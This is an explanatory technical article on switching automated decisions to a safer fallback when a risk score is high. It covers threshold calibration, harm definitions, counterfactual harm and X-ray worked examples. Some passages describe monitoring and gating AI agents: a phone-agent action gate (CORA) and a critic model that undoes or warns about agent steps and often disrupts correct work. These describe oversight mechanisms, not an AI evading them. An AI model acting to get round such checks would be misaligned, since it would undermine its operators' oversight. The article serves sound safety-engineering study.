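# Switching to a safe fallback policy when a risk score is high: how expected harm is bounded and what the caution costs

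## How a threshold divides inputs between a baseline and a safer fallback

Switching to a safe fallback is a way to limit the harm from an automated decision system that its operator wants to keep. The system applies its existing decision rule, the baseline policy, to most inputs, and a more cautious rule, the fallback policy, to inputs with a high numerical risk score. The operator decides beforehand how much harm is acceptable on average, then uses past cases with known outcomes to find the threshold score at which the system should switch to the fallback.

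Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, used a public collection of chest X-rays, each labeled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. For each image, the system picks one of four actions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine or additional testing. Every pairing of an action with a true condition has a loss between 0 and 10. The loss is 10 for doing nothing about pneumonia, 8 for giving antibiotics to a healthy patient, and 6 for sending a healthy patient for more tests. In the main run, harm means a loss of 7 or more. Additional testing serves as the fallback because its loss is never more than 6, so it never causes harm under this definition.

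The baseline here is Risk-Averse Calibration, an earlier procedure that lists the diagnoses that remain plausible for an image and picks the action with the least bad worst-case result across them. On test images, it caused harm 4% of the time. When Joshi and colleagues set a 2% limit on harm, the switching rule sent 6% of the images to additional testing. Harm fell to 2%, and the average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Testing every patient would have eliminated the harm but raised the average loss to 3.42. With a 5% limit, the baseline already complied, so the rule switched no images.

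### Notation and the switching rule

| Symbol | Meaning | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| X | the input | the image |
| Y | the outcome, unknown when the system acts | the patient's true condition |
| π₀ | the baseline policy | Risk-Averse Calibration |
| πₛ | the fallback policy | additional testing for every patient |
| s(X) | the risk score: an estimate of how much harm switching would avert | the estimated chance that the baseline's action does harm |
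| τ | the threshold | the value that the calibration data yield |
| ε | the harm budget | 0.02 |

The rule itself is short:

- if s(X) < τ, take the baseline's action π₀(X);
- if s(X) ≥ τ, take the fallback's action πₛ(X).

An input whose score equals the threshold τ switches to the fallback. Scores run from 0 to 1, so τ = 0 sends every input to the fallback, and Joshi and colleagues add a formal value above 1 that means "never switch". Raising τ leaves more inputs with the baseline. If, on every input, the fallback either never causes the harm or never does worse than the baseline, then raising τ can increase harm but never reduce it.

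The score estimates how much switching from the baseline to the fallback would reduce the risk of harm. Even a dangerous input gets a low score if both would probably fail on it, because switching would help little. In the X-ray case, the fallback is additional testing, which carries no risk of harm, so the reduction equals the baseline's own risk.

Related papers use other conventions, some of them opposite to those used here. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses π₀ for the safe policy and requires only that this policy's average risk stay within the budget, a weaker condition than safety on every input. In *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), the threshold λ increases as the system becomes more cautious, whereas τ decreases. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to an AI agent that operates a phone. The system executes a proposed tap or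 keystroke if its risk score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, a second model chooses whether to ask the user for confirmation, make the agent reconsider, or abort.

### Keeping the baseline wherever the budget allows

Many policies keep harm within ε, and testing every patient is one of them. Joshi and colleagues choose among these policies by agreement with the baseline:

maximise P(π(X) = π₀(X)), subject to P(ℓ(π(X), Y) ≥ c) ≤ ε.

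Here ℓ is the loss and c is the level at which a loss counts as harm, 7 in the case above. If the baseline already meets the budget, the answer is to leave it alone. If even the safest available action on every input would exceed the budget, the problem has no solution. Between these extremes, and with the true probabilities in hand, they prove that the best policy has exactly the threshold form: it switches the inputs on which switching averts the most harm and keeps the baseline on the rest. (The proof assumes that no single input has positive probability, which lets the policy divide inputs with tied scores as finely as it needs to.)

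Every switch reduces agreement with the baseline by the same amount, but the harm averted varies from input to input. Suppose a baseline would harm 40 of 1,000 patients on average, the budget is 20 harms, and the fallback is harmless. Fifty patients each face a 30% chance of harm, for 15 expected harms. Another hundred each face a 10% chance, for 10 more, and the remaining 850 share the other 15. Switching the fifty riskiest patients averts 15 expected harms, and switching half of the next hundred averts 5 more, so 100 switches are enough. An operator who picked patients at random would have to switch 500.

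In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, so a fitted model has to supply the score, and it will rank some inputs wrongly. If the fallback never causes the harm, these mistakes lead to extra switching but don't push expected harm over the budget, because the threshold is set from observed outcomes.

Joshi and colleagues justify valuing agreement by pointing to clinical workflows, rules that a regulator has approved and models whose behaviour users already know. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a much earlier case of reluctance to change in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. A factory's research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, and it needed only a small change to the control software. But the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production completely,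 so the line manager refused. Sha and his co-authors consider this caution reasonable, though they also count the lost productivity.

Sometimes the baseline is attractive simply because it uses less computation. In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues route multiple-choice questions between a small, fast language model (Qwen3-4B) and a larger one that reasons at length before answering (Qwen3-32B), and count a wrong answer as harm. With a limit of 35% wrong answers, a quarter of the questions go to the larger model, and the average question takes 57 trillion arithmetic operations. Lowering the limit to 25% raises the larger model's share to 78% and the average to 138 trillion operations.

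Agreement with the baseline is a poor objective when there is no other reason to keep the baseline. In one X-ray run, a loss of 2 or more counted as harm, the harm budget was 10%, and the fallback was the action a fitted model rated least risky. Using the fallback on every image caused harm 7% of the time, with an average loss of 0.54, while the switching policy caused harm 10% of the time, with an average loss of 0.61. An operator with no regulatory or practical reason to keep the baseline would have done better to use the fallback alone.

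### Training, calibration and test data

The operator splits the labelled cases into training, calibration and test data before fitting anything. The operator fits the predictive model and the score on the training data, uses the calibration data only to set τ, and measures the finished policy's harm and switch rate on the test data. For the X-ray system, Joshi and colleagues use 70% of the images for training and 10% for testing. They split the remaining 20% into two calibration sets, one for τ and one for the baseline, which needs its own calibration. They repeat the experiment with 20 random seeds. The routing experiment uses 5,000 questions for training, 5,000 for calibration and 2,032 for testing.

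The calibration cases are kept separate from the training cases because a model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones. Harm measured on the training cases would look too low, and the resulting threshold would be too high. The calibration cases are also unsuitable for measuring success, because the operator chose τ to keep harm on them below the budget.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise that illustrates a subtle leak. An analyst keeps whichever of two finished models has the lower error on the calibration set, then calibrates on the same set, so the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer who tries five scores on the calibration data and keeps the best makes the same mistake, and should compare them on training data instead.

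Exchangeability is the assumption that connects the calibration cases to the next patient. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw affects the next. Here each Z is a pair (X, Y), and the assumption covers the n calibration cases together with the new one.

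If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any of them once their order is ignored. For a threshold that depends only on this unordered collection, the expected harm on the new case is the average harm over the collection. The operator does not yet know the new outcome when setting τ, so the calibration algorithm counts the new case as harmful. The argument does not require the model to be accurate or the data to follow a particular distribution.

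Ordinary changes can break exchangeability. A hospital may calibrate on last winter's images and then buy a new scanner. For phone agents, Feng and colleagues list changes in app, operating system, device, screen layout and language, and note that successive actions in a session depend on each other. When exchangeability fails, the guarantee must be modified or justified another way.

### A bound on average harm and a promise about one patient

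The probability in the constraint averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new input. A guarantee that the system causes harm at most 2% of the time therefore applies to the whole stream of patients, although a patient may well take it to describe their own case. A group that makes up a tenth of the stream could be harmed at a rate of 20% without exceeding that limit, provided nobody else was harmed.

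*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower blood pressure. Her predicted ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that if one assumes nothing about the distribution and the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 95% for each patient must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because a finite sample cannot rule out that outcomes differ at one patient's exact combination of features. The same reasoning applies to switching. If no calibration set can rule out that the baseline is certain to do harm at a particular input, a rule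 with a guarantee for each input has to switch nearly always.

Their own result is more discouraging because it concerns a weaker requirement, that the 95% hold for every group making up at least a tenth of the population. A method can meet this requirement by giving every patient a 99.5% range, which is much wider, and they prove that no method does essentially better. Guarantees are still possible for a few large groups that the operator names in advance.

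The threshold also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. An unrepresentative set can give a poor threshold, which then applies to every later patient. Angelopoulos and colleagues quantify this effect in their textbook for prediction sets when the cases are independent and no scores tie. At a 90% target, the coverage from a particular calibration set varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 100 calibration cases and about one point for 1,000.

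### Where the idea comes from

Joshi and colleagues trace the practice of withholding risky decisions to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Chow's rule rejects an input, leaving it unclassified, when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful a rejection is compared with an error. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived how rejections affect bounds on the probability of error. Rejection is one possible fallback, but the post-processing problem allows any finite set of actions and has the added goal of preserving an existing rule.

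Control engineers arrived at a similar design while looking for a safe way to upgrade running systems. Critical systems often run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that an upgrade to a minority of the computers then has no effect, while a faulty upgrade to the majority brings the system down. Their Simplex architecture lets a new controller run with a trusted safety controller as a backup. They demonstrated it by balancing an inverted pendulum by computer and inviting the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control program. The bugs could not make the control worse than before.

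Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". His example is the Boeing 777, which normally flies on sophisticated new control software but has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

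The roles are reversed in the X-ray case, where the familiar rule runs by default and the cautious one is used only when the risk score is high. Simplex rejects a command if the resulting physical state might leave the range in which the backup can keep the system stable, and engineers can check this against a model of the machine. A learned score can't be checked this way, so the assurance has to come from data.

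The statistics came from conformal prediction, which attaches to each prediction a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues date its earliest forms to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others in 1998 and 1999, and the version with a separate calibration set to 2002. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) places the method's idea of validity in a tradition that includes Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals of 1937.

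Conformal risk control then extended the method from missed answers to the expected value of any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold moves. In one test, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that an image model misses. With 1,000 calibration images, the model missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits. Switching to a fallback that never causes the harm also gives a loss that moves in only one direction with the threshold. Joshi and colleagues show that prediction sets are a special case, in which the fallback returns every possible answer and so never misses the true one.

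## Defining the harm and checking that the fallback is safe on every input

The operator has to decide which results count as harm before anyone can check that a fallback is safe. For Joshi and colleagues, the operator does this by choosing the loss ℓ(a, y) of each action a under each outcome y, and the cutoff c. A fallback that is safe under one choice of loss and cutoff can be unsafe under another.

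### The loss table and the cutoff

For the X-ray system, the loss function is a table of 16 numbers.

| Action | Healthy | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Additional testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Additional testing counts as harmless at the cutoff of 7, but at a cutoff of 6 it counts as harming every healthy patient. Every other action has a worst loss of at least 8, so at cutoffs of 6 or below the X-ray system has no fallback that is certain to avoid harm. At a cutoff of 9 it has three, including giving everyone antibiotics, because only leaving a sick patient untreated still counts as harm. Raising the cutoff makes a safe fallback easier to find only because fewer bad results count as harm.

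For any table like this one, a fallback that never causes harm exists exactly when some action has a worst loss below c. An operator can check this by reading the rows, without a model or any data. The cutoff discards information about severity. At c = 7, a loss of 7 counts the same as a loss of 10, and a loss of 6 doesn't count at all.

The check is only as reliable as the losses it uses. Joshi and colleagues calculated each loss as 10 minus a usefulness rating taken from *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), which rates each action for each condition from 0 to 10. Kiyani and colleagues produced the ratings with ChatGPT as a proof of concept, and they say that real use would need a fuller process that reflects the interests of everyone involved.

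Testing a healthy patient received a rating of 4, on the grounds that it is often not cost-effective and may lead to unnecessary follow-up procedures. A rating of 3 would have raised the loss from 6 to 7, and testing would have failed the check at a cutoff of 7. When the system tested everyone, the average loss was 3.42. Sick patients contribute at most 3 each to that average, so at least 14% of the patients must have been healthy. With a rating of 3, testing everyone would have counted as harming every healthy patient, while the harm budget was only 2% of patients.

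### Exact-safe, no-worse and safer on average

A fallback πₛ is exact-safe if

ℓ(πₛ(x), y) < c for every input x and every outcome y.

It is no-worse than the baseline π₀ if, for every x and y,

ℓ(πₛ(x), y) ≥ c only when ℓ(π₀(x), y) ≥ c.

A no-worse fallback can cause harm, but only in cases where the baseline would have caused harm too. Every exact-safe fallback is also no-worse.

Raising τ never reduces harm with either kind of fallback, so harm is lowest when the fallback handles every input. At that point, an exact-safe fallback brings harm to zero, but a no-worse fallback might still cause harm 5% of the time, and then no threshold can meet a 2% budget.

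Many proposed fallbacks have only a weaker property, a lower rate of harm on average:

P(ℓ(πₛ(X), Y) ≥ c) < P(ℓ(π₀(X), Y) ≥ c).

A fallback that is safer only on average may harm people whom the baseline would have spared, provided it spares more people than it harms. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same, but half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, the first treatment is no-worse and the second is safer only on average.

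The loss table shows that a fallback can be no-worse than some actions but not others. At a cutoff of 6, testing, antibiotics and quarantine all harm healthy patients, so replacing antibiotics or quarantine with testing never adds harm. Replacing "no action" with testing adds harm when the patient is healthy, because a healthy patient is fine when left alone.

| Cutoff | Testing causes harm if the patient has | Actions that testing can replace without adding harm |
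|---|---|---|
| above 6, up to 10 | (never) | no action, antibiotics, quarantine |
| above 3, up to 6 | no disease | antibiotics, quarantine |
| above 2, up to 3 | no disease, or pneumonia | quarantine |
| above 0, up to 2 | anything except lung opacity | none |

An operator who wants a cutoff of 6 could use this to build a fallback that is no worse than the baseline. The fallback would order a test whenever the baseline proposes antibiotics or quarantine, and otherwise keep the baseline's choice. However, it cannot help a sick patient whom the baseline would send home.

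### What would show that a candidate is safe

Some fallbacks are safe by construction. If harm means leaving out the true label and the fallback outputs every possible label, the operator only has to check that the list of labels is complete. If the list has four medical conditions and a patient has a fifth, the guarantee fails.

Refusing to answer can also be exact-safe. A fixed refusal message contains no wrong dose and no dangerous instructions, so if harm means content of that kind, the operator can confirm that the message is safe by reading it. The operator should also test that the software sends the message and nothing else. But if the list of outcomes includes "the user urgently needed an answer", refusal may have a high loss for that outcome, and reading the message is no longer enough to show that refusing is safe.

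Doing nothing, often called a no-op, is less safe than many people assume. In the X-ray table, it has the highest worst-case loss of any action. An agent that declines to make a payment can't send money to the wrong account, but it can miss a deadline. An operator needs evidence about what happens when nobody acts, and for moving machines this includes what happens later.

Referral to a person and escalation to a stronger model can both produce mistakes. In the routing experiment of Joshi and colleagues, the larger language model answered 23.4% of test questions wrongly, so it is not exact-safe. It is no-worse than the small model only if it never fails on a question that the small model gets right, and its error rate doesn't show whether that is true.

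To test whether the fallback is no worse than the baseline on every input, the operator can run both on the same labelled cases and count the reversals, which are cases where the fallback does harm and the baseline doesn't. One genuine reversal disproves the claim. If there are none in n independent cases, the claim is still unproven, but the true reversal rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.06% for 5,000 cases. Proving the claim for every input requires an argument from the actions and their losses. If the operator has only test results, it is more honest to treat the fallback as one that can cause harm, which requires a different calibration argument.

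It is harder to judge whether the full set of labels is a safe fallback when a person has to act on it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that narrow down the possible labels and require an expert to choose from the rest. Harm here means that an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. The full set does no harm by this definition, because it leaves the expert's choice unrestricted. A smaller set can do harm by excluding the label that the expert would correctly have picked.

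Measuring this harm requires an assumption, because nobody can observe the same expert deciding the same case with and without the system under identical conditions. One option is to assume, though no experiment can verify it, that removing wrong labels never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the unaided expert is right and the system's set of labels omits the true one, so an analyst can count these cases using only unaided decisions.

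A weaker assumption, that removing wrong labels never lowers the probability of a right answer, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the same count as before. The upper end adds the cases in which the unaided expert is wrong although the set contains the true label. When the true label is still available, experts fail at most as often as they do alone, so the extra harm can't exceed their unaided failures. If these cases make up 10% of all cases, the range is ten percentage points wide, too wide to show that harm stays within a budget of 2%.

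### Harm measured against a default action

Straitouri and colleagues compare the system with an expert working alone. Other researchers compare a treatment with no treatment, or a new policy with standard practice. In each case, harm means doing worse than some default. The default can't do worse than itself, so if the operator uses it as the fallback, the fallback is exact-safe by definition.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, base a guarantee on this kind of comparison. Their motivating case is an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. It improves the average, so a policy that maximises average welfare would give it to everyone. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. For a policy π that decides whom to treat, the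 harm rate is

P(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)),

which is the probability that the policy treats someone who would have done better untreated. Jin and Egami keep this rate below a level α that the operator chooses.

We can observe only Y(1) for a treated patient and only Y(0) for an untreated one, never both for the same patient. In the X-ray data, by contrast, the outcome is the patient's condition, which is the same whatever the system does, so one labelled image is enough to calculate the loss of all four actions. Because we never see both outcomes, survival rates from a trial can't distinguish the two treatments described by Richens and colleagues. In a trial of either one, survival would be 80% with treatment and 50% without, even though one treatment harms nobody and the other harms 10% of patients.

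The trial does put a ceiling on the harm. A person harmed by treatment must have a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it, so the probability of harm can't exceed the smaller of the two:

γ(x) = min{1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x)}.

μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the probabilities of a good outcome with and without treatment for people with features x. For the drugs above, γ is 20%, the smaller of 20% and 50%. Jin and Egami guard against this worst case. Using data from a randomised experiment, they count every bad outcome among treated people and every good outcome among untreated people as a possible harm. For each kind of person, they then use whichever group gives the smaller upper bound on harm. Their guarantee holds even if the outcome models are inaccurate, but poor models lead the policy to treat fewer people or the wrong ones.

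The method was applied to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. An outcome counted as good if the participant's belief score was below 50 afterwards, and the limit on harm was 2.5%. The harm figures below are deliberately conservative estimates for 667 test participants.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Estimated share with a good outcome |
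|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Jin and Egami's policy (welfare version) | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |

Treating no one counts as perfectly safe under this definition, but it leaves nine in ten people with their belief. Treating a random 2.5% of people also satisfies the limit, no matter how harmful the treatment is. A harm rate relative to a default should therefore be reported with a second number, such as the share of good outcomes.

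*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that policies chosen by counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than policies chosen by expected outcomes. Suppose a hospital using one of the two drugs limits harm relative to no treatment to 5% of all patients and can't tell patients apart. Since the trial can't rule out harm to 20% of those treated, the hospital could treat only a quarter of its patients, and 42.5% of all patients would die. If it treated everyone, 20% would die. The limit would restrict treatment in this way even if the drug were the harmless one.

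Richens and colleagues defend the counterfactual approach by arguing that a doctor killing a patient is different from a disease killing one, and that counting total deaths ignores the difference. They propose a tradeoff in which harm weighs more heavily than an equal benefit. This is a reasonable ethical position, but the extra deaths still occur, so an operator who adopts it should state how many it is willing to accept.

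The choice of default is also open to dispute. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of wellbeing to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them, and concedes that reasonable people can disagree about that default. When a chatbot refuses a medical question, the refusal harms no one if the default is a world in which the user had no chatbot, but if the default is the answer the baseline would have given, it harms every user who would have received a good one.

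A default that changes over time can also allow a series of switches that each leave at least half of patients better off but together leave most worse off. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a hypothetical case with three options for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the others still have the latent disease. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant form. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics leaves at least half of patients better off, as does switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment would.

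A hospital that adopted each improvement as its new standard would end up with a treatment that does worse than the original in a direct comparison. The same could happen to an operator who compares each new fallback only with the previous one. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank options by expected utility, which can't put A above B, B above C and C above A. In their example, simple scores from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure give all three options the same expected score, 3.5. Comparing each new fallback with the original default as well is a simpler precaution, but it only detects a decline relative to that default.

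### Costs left out of the loss

A fallback can pass every check above because the operator forgot, or chose not to count, some of the harm it causes. The X-ray table, for example, has no separate entry for the time a patient waits for test results. At a cutoff of 7, testing remains exact-safe only if the uncounted harm adds less than 1 point for a healthy patient, 4 for one with pneumonia, 5 for COVID-19 and 7 for lung opacity. The operator can easily compute these margins, c − ℓ(a, y), to see where to look for uncounted harm. A short delay could add 1 point for a healthy but anxious patient, and a delay that let pneumonia become severe could add 4.

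Unmet need is easy to miss because people who give up after a refusal often leave no record, whereas a wrong answer may produce a complaint. Calibration data collected from complaints would therefore make refusal look harmless. To measure this harm, the operator would have to follow up with a sample of the people the system refused to help.

The harm from a fallback can depend on how many cases are switched to it. Suppose the fallback is a human reviewer, who makes harmful mistakes on 2% of cases when seeing 50 a day and on 10% when seeing 100. The operator lowers the threshold so that referrals rise from 50 to 100 a day, and the additional 50 cases each had a 10% risk of harm under the baseline. Expected harms across these 100 cases rise from 6 a day (1 from the reviewer and 5 from the baseline) to 10. No entry in a table of actions and outcomes can represent this effect, because it depends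 on the total number of referrals. The operator needs a cap on referrals, or evidence that reviewers perform as well at the heaviest load the threshold could produce as they do at lighter loads.

### A test of interventions on AI agents

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of interventions with a drawback that their designers might overlook. They studied language-model agents that work through tasks in several steps. At each step, a second, small model, the critic, estimated how likely the agent was to fail. When the estimate exceeded a threshold, normally 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

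The critic's AUROC was 0.94, so it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues tested it with three agents on multi-step factual questions (HotPotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld).

They ran each task with and without the critic and compared the results. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone and completes with intervention. A disruption is the reverse. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that become recoveries, and d the share of its successes that become disruptions. The success rate then changes by

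p·r − (1 − p)·d,

and intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d). If disruptions are as likely as recoveries, the agent must already fail more than half the time before intervention is worthwhile.

No form of intervention raised any agent's average success rate on the factual questions. The best version left GLM-4.7 unchanged at 70.3% and lowered Qwen-3-8B from 57.0% to 54.7%. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. The household chores were so hard that Qwen-3-8B completed only 5.8% of them alone, but the warnings raised its success rate to 8.6%.

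Changing the threshold did not rescue the intervention. These are the success rates for Qwen-3-8B on the factual questions when the system undid the last action:

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 57% |

If the fallback had never been worse than the policy it replaced, every threshold would have given at least the baseline 57%, apart from random variation, and success would have fallen towards 57% as interventions became rarer. The best of the six thresholds gave only 54%. The individual figures are noisy because the set has only 100 questions. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, the sweep gave 51% while the main experiment averaged 54.7%, so the ranking of neighbouring thresholds means little. The shortfall at all six thresholds is more informative, and the losses for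 MiniMax-M2.1 are far too large to be noise.

Other comparisons suggest that the intervention caused the harm, not the prediction. Intervening at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, close to the critic's 51%. Even a perfect critic that intervened only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail would have raised success to just 64.7%. Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the start, when the agent already had the right answer. After the system undid the agent's first action, the agent often abandoned that answer and searched unnecessarily, which triggered further interventions.

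Retrying a step can lead an agent to give up a correct answer, a harm that is missed if one counts only the failures a retry might prevent. Each such disruption is a counterexample to the claim that the fallback is no worse than the baseline. Some of the recorded disruptions may be due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one unassisted run and fail on the next. Choosing the better of two runs with perfect hindsight gave Qwen-3-8B a success rate of 68%, 11 points above its usual rate. An operator can separate the effect of retrying from chance by running the baseline twice and comparing the two runs.

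Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. Their pilot on the household chores gave a failure rate of about 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. At those recovery and disruption rates, intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and it did help in the full test. But the disruption rate rested on very few tasks, because an agent that completes 11% of 50 tasks has only five or six successes to disrupt per run. The results also cover only two simple interventions and three agents, and stronger agents may cope better with a correction. Each new agent and type of task therefore needs its own measurements.

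Even a favourable pilot would show only that the intervention is safer on average. The condition p > d/(r + d) can hold despite many disruptions, as long as recoveries outnumber them, so it can't replace a check for safety on every input.

### Checklist for a proposed fallback

1. List every action and outcome, including outcomes in which someone needed the help that the fallback withholds. Ask the people who would bear the consequences to review the losses.
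2. Fix the cutoff before finding out which fallbacks pass.
3. Find the fallback's worst loss. If it is below the cutoff, accept the fallback as exact-safe and record the smallest margin. If a plausible missing cost exceeds that margin, reject the claim.
4. If the worst loss reaches the cutoff, look for a case in which the fallback causes harm and the baseline doesn't. One such case rules out "no-worse". To accept the label, require an argument that covers every input, since a clean test set is not enough.
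5. If harm is relative to a default, name the default, keep it fixed through later upgrades, and report outcomes for everyone alongside the harm rate.
6. Test people and shared services at the heaviest load the threshold could send them, or cap the number of switches.
7. Run the baseline and the complete switching system on the same tasks, and count disruptions as well as recoveries. If the fallback is safer only on average, don't calibrate it as though it were safe on every input.

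## Building the score that decides which inputs to switch

A fallback that passes these checks still has a drawback each time it takes over, so the operator wants to use it on the inputs where it prevents the most harm, and ranks inputs by a risk score to find them. Practical scores estimate an ideal score, which the operator could compute if they knew the true probabilities.

### The ideal score

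For an action a and an input x, let

g(a, x) = P(ℓ(a, Y) ≥ c | X = x).

An action's conditional harm is the probability that it causes harm, given everything the system observes about the input. Suppose that among patients with a certain kind of X-ray, 10% are healthy, 70% have pneumonia, 15% have COVID-19 and 5% have lung opacity. An action's conditional harm is then the sum of the probabilities of the conditions for which its loss reaches the cutoff.

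| Action | Conditional harm at cutoff 7 | Conditional harm at cutoff 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 90% | 90% |
| Antibiotics | 25% | 30% |
| Quarantine | 80% | 85% |
| Additional testing | 0% | 10% |

Joshi and colleagues write g₀(x) for the conditional harm of the baseline's action and g\*(x) for the smallest conditional harm of any action. The ideal score is the difference:

Δ(x) = g₀(x) − g\*(x).

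If the baseline action for this X-ray is antibiotics, Δ is 25% at a cutoff of 7 and 20% at a cutoff of 6. If the baseline action is testing, Δ is zero at both cutoffs because no other action is safer.

With an exact-safe fallback, g\*(x) is zero for every input, so Δ(x) is the baseline's conditional harm. The operator then only has to estimate how likely the baseline is to cause harm. With any other fixed fallback πₛ, the benefit of switching is g₀(x) − g(πₛ(x), x). This is negative on inputs where the fallback is riskier than the baseline, which never happens if the fallback is no-worse.

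### Why the best policy switches the highest scores

Let G₀ be the average of g₀(X) over all inputs, which is the baseline's overall harm rate. Let G\* be the average of g\*(X), the lowest harm rate that any policy can reach. Theorem 3.1 of Joshi and colleagues is the threshold result introduced earlier. In this notation, its three cases are:

- If G\* > ε, no policy meets the budget.
- If G₀ ≤ ε, the best policy is the baseline itself.
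- If G\* ≤ ε < G₀, the best policy switches the inputs with the highest Δ to their least harmful action and keeps the baseline on the rest. Its expected harm is exactly ε.

The proof treats the problem as one of spending a budget. Take any policy that keeps harm within ε. Wherever it departs from the baseline, replace its action with the least harmful one. Harm can't rise and agreement can't fall, so the only remaining choice is the set S of inputs to leave with the baseline. The expected harm is then

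G\* + E[Δ(X) · 1{X ∈ S}],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Since G\* is unavoidable, the operator has B = ε − G\* left to spend, and each input kept with the baseline spends Δ(x) of it. All inputs count equally towards agreement, so the operator should keep the cheapest ones first and stop when the budget runs out. The threshold τ is the price at which that happens.

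To check that no other set keeps more inputs, suppose τ is above zero and write 1 as (1 − Δ/τ) + Δ/τ. Any set S that stays within the budget then satisfies

P(X ∈ S) ≤ E[max{0, 1 − Δ(X)/τ}] + B/τ.

The right-hand side is the same for every S, and we reach it by adding inputs to S in order of how much of the budget they use, smallest first. In other words, a policy can add an input that uses more than τ of the budget only by giving up inputs that use τ or less, and it has to give up more than one for each one it adds.

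### An example with three groups

Suppose the inputs fall into three groups and the fallback is exact-safe.

| Group | Share of inputs | Baseline harm within the group | Contribution to overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |

The baseline's overall harm is 4.7%, and the budget is 2%. Keeping all of groups A and B uses 1.7%. The remaining 0.3% is enough to keep a tenth of group C, or 1% of all inputs, since 1% × 30% = 0.3%. The best policy therefore switches the other 9% of inputs. Switching inputs at random would reduce every group's contribution in the same proportion, so lowering overall harm from 4.7% to 2% would require switching about 57% of inputs.

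A rule that switches every input with a score at or above τ can't split group C if all its members have the same score. It would switch the whole group, 10% of inputs, and leave expected harm at 1.7%. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and lets the operator use the rest of the budget.

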